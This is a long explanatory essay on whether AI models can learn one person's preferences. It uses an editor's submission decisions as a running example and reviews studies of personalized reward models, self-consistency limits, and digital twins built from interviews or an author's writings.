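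Chang answers with an example, which Goodman (2021) recounts in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A person who has tried both apple pie and lemon sorbet is choosing between them purely on taste. She finds neither tastier, even after whipped cream improves the pie. Chang argues that this person can hardly be missing a fact about the desserts, because only her own taste counts. But people can be unsure of their own tastes, especially when the difference is small, and the philosopher John Broome has argued that "better than" may just be vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair.

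If options can be on a par, the editor's choice doesn't show that she thought the chosen piece was at least as good as the other. She also doesn't have to choose arbitrarily. According to Chang, when the reasons that come from the options don't settle the choice, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to some feature of an option. The editor might decide that her magazine will publish first-person accounts, and take the memoir for that reason. She now has a reason to prefer memoirs, but she hasn't discovered that they were better all along.

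Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve such choices. A model could guess what she will choose, perhaps quite accurately. But if it picked the memoir because she had chosen memoirs in six of ten close calls, it would be treating a slight habit as a preference. It would do better to report that both pieces are acceptable, let her choose, and then follow any commitment she makes.

She could also be indifferent and vary her choices on purpose. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this can be a stable way of deciding, but add that the patients who need the kidney do care about the result.

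### Why her choices can't settle it

Even if the editor chose at random, she could appear to have changed her mind. If she compared the same two essays six times without recognising them, there would be a chance of about 16% (10 sequences out of 64) that her picks would switch exactly once, for example from A three times to B three times. Across hundreds of pairs, chance alone would produce dozens of apparent changes of mind. Real changes are even harder to identify from her archive, because it normally contains one decision per submission.

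Parity is just as hard to detect, even by improving essay A slightly. Suppose A and B were exactly equal before the improvement, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the improvement adds 0.1 to A's score. She would then pick the improved version 52.5% of the time, and telling that apart from 50% would take thousands of picks. So if she doesn't favour the improved essay, the essays may be on a par, or they may have been equal and her choices noisy.

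Repeating the questions more times can show that a person's answers changed, but not why. If two answers from the same afternoon agree more often than two answers from different months, moment-to-moment noise can't be the only cause of the disagreement. In the kidney study, the steady groups used fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have been getting tired, in which case a model should probably follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow their later ones. The researchers think this uncertainty may be a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and suggest collecting people's reasons too.

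Reasons would help, but people don't always describe their choices well. In the appendices to *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants with steady answers had the largest gap between the weights they said they gave to the features and the fitted weights, probably because they said they used more features than they did. The publisher might learn more by showing the editor her two verdicts on the memoir and asking whether one was a mistake. The editor should be allowed to answer that either would have been fine.

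### What self-consistency implies

Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same case again. A model can agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. If the editor agrees with her own earlier decisions only 82% of the time, a model can still agree with her more than 82% of the time.

Suppose she has a settled verdict, accept or reject, on every submission. Each time she judges one, she departs from that verdict with probability e, regardless of which submission it is and of what she did before. Her answers in two sessions match if she follows the settled verdict both times or departs from it both times:

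P(two sessions agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

If e is 10%, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Now take a model that always gives her settled verdict. It agrees with her in any one session whenever she follows that verdict herself:

P(model agrees with one session) = 1 − e

This is 90%. The model does better because a comparison between two sessions includes her errors twice, while a comparison with the model includes them once. (Models of judges could outperform the judges partly for the same reason.)

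An imperfect model can still agree with one of her sessions more often than she agrees with herself. If it misses her settled verdict in a fraction m of cases, independently of her own departures from it, it agrees with a session with probability (1 − e)(1 − m) + em, which is 0.9 − 0.8m here. This is above her self-consistency of 82% as long as m is below 10%. Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's self-consistency, as some researchers do, can therefore give a result above 100%.

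The limit is 90% rather than 82%. No model given only the submission can do better on average, because her departures don't depend on anything in it. A model also given the day and time might predict some of her careless Friday-afternoon rejections, though the publisher may not want them reproduced.

All of this depends on her errors being independent. Suppose they aren't, and let c be the probability that she departs from her settled verdict in both sessions. Then

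P(two sessions agree) = 1 − 2e + 2c

With independent errors, c is e², or 1%. But suppose her settled verdict is the one she would give after careful thought, and she departs from it whenever an old friend submits something. If these are the same 10% of cases in both sessions, c is 10%. The two sessions then agree completely, while the model of her settled verdict agrees with each of them only 90% of the time. The two agreement rates are equal when c is 5%, meaning that she repeats half her departures. High self-consistency can therefore reflect a steady bias. It can also reflect her memory of the first session. The kidney researchers could shuffle the features to disguise a repeated pair, but an editor will probably recognise a 7,000-word essay she read last month.

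Averages can also hide differences between cases. Suppose she never wavers on 80% of submissions and chooses at random on the other 20%. She still departs from her most common answer 10% of the time in the long run, but now two sessions agree 90% of the time, as often as the best possible model would agree with her. On the cases where she chooses at random, she has no settled verdict for a model to learn. The kidney results fall between this and the simple case, since people were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and wavered on hard ones, though not completely at random.

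The publisher can't tell from two sessions whether her settled verdicts have changed, but the answer affects how often a model could agree with her. Suppose that between the sessions she changes her mind about 10% of submissions, and in each session she also departs from her current verdict 10% of the time. Her answers in the two sessions will match about 76% of the time. They would also match about 76% of the time if she had never changed her mind and departed from her verdicts 14% of the time. In the first case, a model of her current verdicts could agree with her new answers 90% of the time, and a model of her old verdicts 82%. In the second, the limit would be 86%.

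The same arithmetic applies to the higher error rates for unsteady people. Suppose two participants have equally good models, each missing the participant's settled verdict 10% of the time. If the first participant departs from their settled verdicts 2% of the time and the second 20%, the measured error will be about 12% for the first and 26% for the second. So some of the gap that Keswani and colleagues found may come from noise in the answers they tested the models on, rather than from worse models. We can't calculate how much from the published departure rates, because the repeated pairs weren't typical of the rest.

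The publisher could reduce this problem by asking the editor to judge his 200 held-back submissions again and testing the model only on those she judged the same way both times. If her errors are independent and e is 10%, those repeated verdicts match her settled ones about 99% of the time. But this would remove many close calls, and Boerstler and colleagues note that difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

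## How well AI systems predict one person's preferences

The editor's 2,000 decisions are few by the standards of AI training, but most people leave a record of far fewer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses data from PRISM, a project in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. The average user there had fewer than six conversations. A model of one of these users has to get most of its information from other people's choices or from what a language model has already learned about people in general. Researchers call this kind of modeling personalization, and their methods differ mainly in how much they rely on other people's data.

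### Ways to build a personal score

The simplest method is to train one reward model per person. The publisher trains it only on the editor's picks, so other people's tastes can't dilute hers. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), this should in theory work best with enough data. With less data, the model still has to learn everything from her picks, including what nearly all editors agree on, such as that a finished article is better than a fragment.

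A shared model learns those things from everyone. The developers pool many people's picks, label each pick with the person who made it, and train a single reward model that takes the label into account. In one version, training also finds a short list of numbers for each person, called an embedding, which the reward model uses along with the text. Training then reduces a mixture of two errors:

α × (error in predicting the pick for this person) + (1 − α) × (error in predicting it for a generic user)

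The second part makes the model learn what people have in common, and α sets the balance.

A related method gives each person a few weights instead. It trains K scoring functions that everyone shares, and a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the shared scores. For person u, prompt x and answer y, Lee and colleagues write this as a formula equivalent to

r_u(x, y) = w_1·φ_1(x, y) + w_2·φ_2(x, y) + … + w_K·φ_K(x, y)

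Each φ is a shared score, perhaps for formality or concision. Each w is one of the person's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are three shared scores, which happen to track candour, reporting and wit. The nurse's memoir scores 9, 3 and 2, and the bus report scores 3, 8 and 1. If the editor's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the memoir gets 5.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 6.5 and the bus report gets 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.1 = 4.3. The difference is 2.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will pick the memoir 90% of the time. If another editor's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the memoir gets 4.1 and the bus report gets 6.3, so the formula predicts that this editor will pick the bus report 90% of the time.

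Psychologists fitted the same kind of formula to clinicians' judgments, but they had to choose the cues themselves. Here, training finds the K scores that best explain many people's picks, and these scores need not correspond to candour or any other named quality. Because the weights can't be negative, the formula can represent someone who dislikes formal prose only if one of the shared scores rewards informal prose.

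The shared scores already exist when a new person arrives, so a method only needs to find that person's weights. Some methods do this with a short round of training. Lee and colleagues instead train a second network, an encoder, to infer the person's type from a few of their picks. A type is a position in a space where people with similar tastes are close together. For each pick, the encoder estimates this position and a variance, which is larger when the estimate is less certain. The method then averages the estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance.

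For example, love of candour might be measured on a single scale from 0 to 1. One of the editor's picks gives an estimate of 0.8 with a variance of 0.04, and another gives 0.2 with a variance of 0.16. Their weights are 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/0.16 = 6.25, so the combined estimate is (25 × 0.8 + 6.25 × 0.2) / 31.25 = 0.68. Each shared score also has a position in the space, and the closer the editor is to it, the greater her weight on that score.

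The combined variance is 1 / 31.25, or 0.032, lower than either original variance. It falls with every pick, even when the picks point in opposite directions, as these do. An editor who picks candid memoirs and dry reports about equally often could therefore get a confident estimate between the two, unless the encoder assigns high variance to her individual picks.

A developer can also skip the training and instead put the person's past judgments into a language model's prompt, followed by a new case, and ask what that person would choose. If there are too many judgments to include, software can retrieve the ones most similar to the new case. This method depends on the model's ability to infer from a handful of examples what the person looks for.

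### Simulated users and real ones

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including separate models, embeddings, an encoder and retrieval. Only one of their three datasets, TL;DR, contains choices made by people, with five annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts. The other two datasets simulate users. P-SOUPS uses personas with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models.

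Embeddings gave the best results on all three datasets, beating separate models, the second-best method, by up to 6%. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. But on TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, nearly all the methods did about equally well. The majority's choice matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for personalization to add.

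Retrieval was the exception. When Dong and colleagues gave a language model the person's three past comparisons most similar to the new one, its predictions were close to random guessing. They suspect that the model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was too weak to learn much from examples in a prompt.

Lee and colleagues' results show a similar difference between simulated and real users. The table compares their method with a reward model trained on everyone's picks without regard to who made them. Guessing would score 50%.

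| Data | Who made the choices | Unpersonalized | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Simulated users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR summaries | People | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM conversations | People | 60.1% | 61.8% |

Personalization removed about half of the errors for simulated users and about one in twenty for real people. Some personalized methods did worse than no personalization. One of them predicted 81.1% of the choices of new simulated users in the most diverse group, compared with 90.5% for the unpersonalized model.

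A simulated user applies the same function every time. Real people may be harder to predict because their choices are noisy, because they provide few examples, or because they mostly agree and their remaining differences are subtle. Dong and colleagues define "room for personalization" as the gap between an unpersonalized model's accuracy and the person's self-consistency, although, as we saw earlier, a model can exceed that self-consistency. They list the consistency of the TL;DR annotators as unknown, so we don't know how much of the gap a better method could close.

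Other tests have produced larger gains. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that gives a model a user's earlier documents. But LaMP includes tasks such as writing headlines in a particular person's style, which is different from predicting which of two articles that person would think is better.

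Personalization can also damage a model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose reward model on one user's picks at a time, then ran a standard test of whether it could still recognise safe answers and sound reasoning. Its scores fell by up to 20% after training on simulated users' picks, but changed little after training on the TL;DR annotators' picks. The publisher could ignore such a loss if he used the model only to sort submissions. It would matter if he used it to train a general assistant, which might learn to please the editor and become worse at reasoning.

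### Past judgments, reasons and clicks

The experiment closest to the publisher's problem tested whether a language model can predict a person's judgments better if it knows how they reached their earlier ones. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one set of pairs and the more harmless answer in another, with "neutral" as a third option. Each set had 21 annotators, and ten people worked on both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs in each set they worked on, for 4,200 judgments in all.

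The software recorded what the annotators clicked on, in what order and for how long. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. For each set, He and colleagues set aside 60 of each person's judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight of these examples, with or without the click records and spoken reasons.

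The language model made each prediction in two steps. It first predicted whether the person would prefer one answer over the other. If it predicted a preference, it then predicted which answer they would prefer, using a second prompt with examples in which the person had preferred one.

The best combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, was 9.9 percentage points more accurate on harmlessness than the same model with no information about the person. On helpfulness it was 5.8 points more accurate. These are the best of many results. The averages over four language models and all numbers of examples are lower:

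| Information in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments, clicks and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

On helpfulness, past judgments alone added only half a point, and nearly all of the improvement came from the reasons. Click records made the predictions worse whether or not the prompt also contained reasons. The reasons took about five times as long to collect as the click records, but a language model presumably can't infer much from the fact that somebody spent 14 seconds on a paragraph.

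The editor could explain some of her decisions in the same way. Her explanations could make a model more accurate even if they didn't give the real reasons for her decisions, because someone who often talks about candour may reliably favour candid essays for some other reason. Greater accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the model's predictions depend on the same things as her decisions.

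Using eight examples was hardly better than using four. The other 1,992 decisions in the editor's archive could still be useful, because He and colleagues drew the examples at random and never showed a model more than eight at each step. A reward model trained on the whole archive, or a prompt with her most relevant decisions, might do better.

### Benchmarks without the person's own choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested many reward models and language models on 2,830 questions that people had asked about the arts, their personal lives and society. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three areas, at 75.94%. The people who asked the questions never chose between the answers, so this figure doesn't show how often AI systems can predict a person's preference.

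Each question came with a rubric of about five points that an answer should cover for that user, based on needs the user had stated. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it, and the benchmark counts the first as the user's choice. Ma and colleagues had other people check whether the first answer satisfied the rubric better, and it nearly always did. This doesn't show that the user would have preferred it. Gemini 3 Flash also got the highest score for telling the two answers apart, and having written them may have given it an advantage.

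The main test also gives the models no information about the user. Ma and colleagues had a good reason for this, since most reward models have never learned to use a profile and did worse with one. But the model that scored 75.94% was given only the question and the two answers, so it must have predicted what people in general would want.

General advice often matches a user's personal rubric. In one example, a user has a problem at work, and the rubric includes communicating with a supervisor. The answer that follows the rubric recommends a conversation, while the other covers narrow technical matters. A model can pick the first answer without knowing anything about the user. The answers that followed the rubric also got higher ratings for general helpfulness, between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others.

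Style may account for some of the remaining difference. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of". They picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style can't explain the models' performance, but it shows only that style can't explain all of it.

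When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's rubric, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. So the model could apply the criteria once it had them, at least to answers that one model had written to follow or avoid them. Working out the criteria from a user's history is harder. Adding raw profiles lowered accuracy, but using a separate model to predict the rubric from the history recovered the loss and often gave better results than using no profile. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalized reward model. Adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results with one base model, but only 5 of 15 with a smaller one.

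The benchmark contains only one question per user, so it can't test whether a model learns a person's standard and applies it to a series of new cases, which would be the publisher's main concern. A high score also doesn't clearly predict success in writing for a user. When six reward models selected answers from 16 drafts, their ranking on the benchmark had a correlation of only 0.26 with how well those answers satisfied the users' rubrics.

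*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used more human judgments, but they came from annotators rather than the users themselves. A language model extracted facts about real people from their conversations with a chatbot. Three annotators then judged whether the facts were right, which ones should affect the answer to a new question, and whether an answer that used the relevant facts was better than a generic one.

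Models made mistakes at each stage. The most common problem with the extracted facts was overgeneralization, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. The annotators judged about 20% of the facts relevant to a new question, while the language models chose 40% to 60%. Even when the models received only facts that most annotators considered relevant, the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than generic ones.

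Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how much the annotators would prefer the personalized answers. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average human ratings. Two recent language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well without this training, at 0.36 and 0.31.

These correlations are low partly because the annotators disagreed. Their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If another annotator agreed with each of the three to the same degree, that person's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at roughly

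0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) = 0.44

So the models did somewhat worse than one more stranger would have, which is less alarming than a correlation of 0.3 might sound. The reward models also had little to learn from, since there were only 367 averaged ratings in total. Neither comparison measures how well a model could predict what the actual users would have preferred, because the annotators were also guessing, based on facts such as the user being a Java developer.

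### What a personal model has to beat

A model that rejected every submission would agree about 90% of the time with an editor who rejects about 90% of them. A personal model should therefore at least beat a program that always guesses the person's most common answer. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model given examples and reasons did not beat this baseline for any annotator.

The design may partly explain this. In the prompts about whether a person had a preference, He and colleagues balanced the examples so that about half were neutral, regardless of how often the person gave that answer. Someone who answered "neutral" 70% of the time would have looked the same in that respect as someone who did so 20% of the time. Balanced examples help a model learn *when* a person is neutral, but don't show it how often that happens.

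To show personalization, a model must also predict a person's preferences better with information about that person than without it. The newest models in these studies were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both now have successors. A stronger model may learn more from the same eight examples, but it will probably also predict better with none. The publisher should therefore test the same model with and without the editor's archive, to avoid attributing a newer model's improvement to the archive. In the PersonaJudge experiment, the choice among four older models made little difference.

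Examples from someone else can also improve predictions, because they show a model what the task is and how people use the labels. He and colleagues checked for this by giving the language models another annotator's examples, which helped far less than the person's own. This is their best evidence that the models had learned something about individuals. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* uses a similar comparison for experts who score product ideas. One AI judge gets only a rubric, another gets scores from a mixture of experts, and a third gets past scores from the expert it is trying to predict.

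The publisher could do this with a rival editor's archive. If a model trained on the rival's decisions predicted his editor's decisions as well as the model trained on her own, her model would have learned how magazine editors judge in general rather than how she does. If the rival has already read the same submissions, the rival's verdicts are another baseline. They may be a strong one, because the majority's choice matched individual TL;DR annotators more than 80% of the time.

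These comparisons are most informative when the editor and other people disagree. In PersonaJudge, annotators departed from the group's answer on about 20% to 23% of the pairs. The personalized models got about 36% of these pairs right, while picking one of the three answers at random would get about 33% right, so the models had learned very little about why people disagreed with the group. He and colleagues present the result as a strength of personalization, since a method that always predicts the group's answer gets all of these pairs wrong.

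Even a model that passes all these tests may have learned how a person tends to answer rather than the standards they judge by. Ten of the annotators judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and those who often chose "neutral" in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73. A model could become more accurate by learning that someone is reluctant to take sides, without learning anything about what that person considers helpful.

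### The hardest people to predict

PersonaJudge's accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness and from 38% to 57% on harmlessness. On helpfulness, people who answered "neutral" more often were harder to predict (a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy). This is partly because a random guess is right half the time for someone who only uses the other two answers, but a third of the time for someone who uses all three equally. PersonaJudge also skipped the question about neutrality for two annotators who hardly ever gave that answer, which made them easier to predict.

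People who disagreed with the group were also harder to predict, with a correlation of −0.68 on helpfulness. This would be expected if the language models relied on general opinion whenever the examples didn't make a person's preference clear. But someone who is hard to predict on one task may not be hard to predict on another. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the models' accuracy on one task had a correlation of only 0.18 with their accuracy on the other, although ten people are too few to be sure.

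Dong and colleagues' simulations suggest that the choice of method matters most for users who often disagree with the majority. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model for this user captured their preferences, but a reward model trained on everyone's picks did not. The shared model with embeddings, which had the best average accuracy, captured them only partly.

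If the editor is also a dissenter, whose magazine is known for pieces that other editors turn down, pooling her picks with theirs could raise the model's overall accuracy but make it worse at recognising those pieces. The publisher could check by training one model on the pooled picks and another on hers alone, then comparing them only on submissions that she accepted and a rival rejected.

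## Imitating a whole person from interviews or writings

Even if the magazine had lost its archive of decisions, the publisher could build a digital twin of the editor from her editorials, letters and interviews. He would put the material into a language model's prompt, tell the model to answer as she would, and ask it new questions. With enough material, he could instead fine-tune the model, training it further on her words until it tends to produce text like hers. He could check the twin by asking the editor the same questions and comparing the answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

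Researchers have mostly tested twins on survey questions, because they can put the same survey to thousands of people and their twins.

### Two hours of interview

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script by sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. Each twin's prompt contained the person's whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words. The people and their twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played games for money. Two weeks later, the people repeated the survey, questionnaire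 and games.

The twins gave the same survey answers as the people they imitated 68.85% of the time, while those people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The study's best-known result, that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, is the first figure divided by the second. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this measure.

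The twins got nearly a third of the answers wrong, so the 85% isn't the share they got right. The figure also doesn't show how well a twin would do if it knew nothing about the person. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. The last column below shows each result divided by people's own consistency.

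| Method | Same answer as the person | Share of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

So a program that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75%. If we count from there, the interview twins covered half the distance to people's own consistency, since (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50. The twins that also had survey answers covered two-thirds of it. (As we saw earlier, a model can in principle score above 100% on this scale.)

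Some of the questions the twins answered correctly had little to do with judgment. One was whether the person has a supervisor at work, and a model can guess the answer for someone who mentions being a full-time student. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four more in ten.

The twins were nearly as accurate with much shorter transcripts. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7%, so people's wording mattered very little. This is encouraging for a publisher who can get only half an hour of the editor's time. But the broad facts of a person's life may be enough to predict many survey answers, whereas the editor's verdict on a borderline essay presumably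 depends on much finer details.

The interviews didn't help with the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview twins' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, the same as if they had predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The editor's interviews could mislead in the same way if she says she'd always run a difficult piece over a popular one but chooses the popular one when she has an issue to sell.

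### Larger tests and newer questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for testing twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, then repeated some of the questions to measure how consistently people answered. Each twin received one person's answers about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, and had to predict how that person had answered 88 other questions. Most of these came from classic experiments on biased reasoning and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

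The twins were 71.72% accurate and people were 81.72% consistent with themselves, so the twins reached about 88% of self-consistency. But random answers were 59.17% accurate, or 72% of self-consistency. They score this high because the measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and counts as 83% accurate.

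In many of their errors, the twins were better informed or more logical than the people they imitated. When asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number. About 45% of people, but only 4% of the twins, refused a hypothetical vaccine that protected against a flu with a 10% risk of death but carried a 5% risk of death itself.

The same group then ran a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers gave each twin all of its participant's answers from the first survey and compared the twins with simpler methods.

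| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers from the first survey | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The difference was 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation did improve, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but the better-informed twins put the two people in the right order.

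A correlation of about 0.20 is still weak, and much lower than the ones Park and colleagues report. One reason is that the two groups calculate it differently. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and check whether the twins give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. Park and colleagues take one person at a time and check whether the twin gives higher answers on the questions where that person did. A twin can do well on the second measure by giving typical answers. For example, most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic (the averages in Twin-2K-500 are 4.0 and 2.7 out of 5), so a typical profile fits most of them fairly well. Park and colleagues' demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, yet their average error was about the same as if they had given everyone the average scores.

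Likewise, a twin might rank twenty submissions much as the editor does simply because most editors would rank them that way. To use the stricter measure, the publisher would need several editors and their twins to judge the same submissions. He could then check whether the twins' ratings predict which editor would like a given essay most.

The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers differed from those of the person it imitated by 25.2% of the scale, from those of a model with no personal information by 17.5%, and from those of a twin given only demographics by 13.2%. A twin of the editor might similarly judge the nurse's memoir as a well-read person of the editor's age and politics would, which isn't much use if the editor is known for unusual choices.

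Better models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. They also trained a separate conventional prediction program for each outcome, using the same personal data and up to 650 other people's answers to that question. The correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the first survey contained little information about the new outcomes, although 650 people may be too few for a program that has to find patterns in hundreds of answers.

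The results in Park and colleagues' 2026 revision are more favourable. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers agreed with the people they imitated 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal information 64% of the time. Twins built from demographics agreed with the people 61% of the time and with the model 75% of the time. The spread of the twins' answers was 70% of the human spread with demographics and 87% with interviews and survey answers. Several of the researchers have a stake in Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded.

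The two sets of results probably differ mainly because the material matched the questions more closely in the revised study. There, a twin could predict a person's opinions on some social issues from their opinions on others. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict reactions to a hiring algorithm from personality tests and logic puzzles. Park and colleagues say an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting for a task about exercise. So the publisher should interview the editor about essays, preferably particular ones, rather than about her childhood.

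Twins also seem to do better on questions that many people have already written about. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that twins as a group came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published this through Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer. Peng and colleagues saw something similar in experiments on default options. Their twins stuck with the default in a well-known experiment, as people do, but didn't reproduce the effect in a new one. In both cases the language model may have been drawing on published results instead of the information about the people, and a new submission would have no published results to draw on.

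### Passing for an author

Park and colleagues' result concerns recorded answers to questionnaires, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes as "a deliberately narrow facet" of matching a person. Questionnaires don't test whether a twin sounds like the person it imitates. Other researchers have tested this using authors who left a large body of writing.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then put the same questions to the model and kept its first four answers to each, without picking the best. For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and tried to identify his.

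The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If an expert either recognised the real answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61/5 ≈ 0.51). Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, 98 people recruited online averaged 1.2 out of 5, which is close to guessing. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably fool more of the experts.

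The task doesn't measure how often the model agreed with Dennett. An answer could fool an expert because it used Dennett's vocabulary and his kind of example, even if he would have rejected its conclusion. An expert could also recognize an answer as the machine's because the wording didn't sound like Dennett, even if it reached the same conclusion he would have. To measure agreement, the researchers would have had to ask Dennett which of the machine's answers he accepted.

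*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of 50 celebrated authors with imitations by 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain, and then wrote up to 450 words. Three AI models worked from the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the original passages that the writers had imitated.

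Readers compared one human and one AI imitation at a time without knowing which was which. They picked the better written one or, with the author's real passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows how often they picked the AI's version. (The figures for prompted models come from converting the published odds ratios into percentages.)

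| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers judging style picked the fine-tuned models' passages over the human ones 74% of the time. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds more dramatic. It divides the odds of picking the AI (0.74/0.26, or about 2.8) by the odds of picking the human (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35), so the result is roughly the square of the 2.8 a reader might expect. Still, training on one author's books clearly changed the result. It also made the AI's passages much harder to detect. A leading detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

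The study compared the AI with graduate students imitating a famous author, not with the author. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they had trained on complete works, while the instructions for the human writers contained only 20 samples. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model could keep up the imitation for a whole book.

### Writing like her and judging like her

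Suppose the publisher fine-tunes a model on everything the editor has written, and her own staff mistake its editorials for hers. He still doesn't know whether the model would accept the nurse's memoir.

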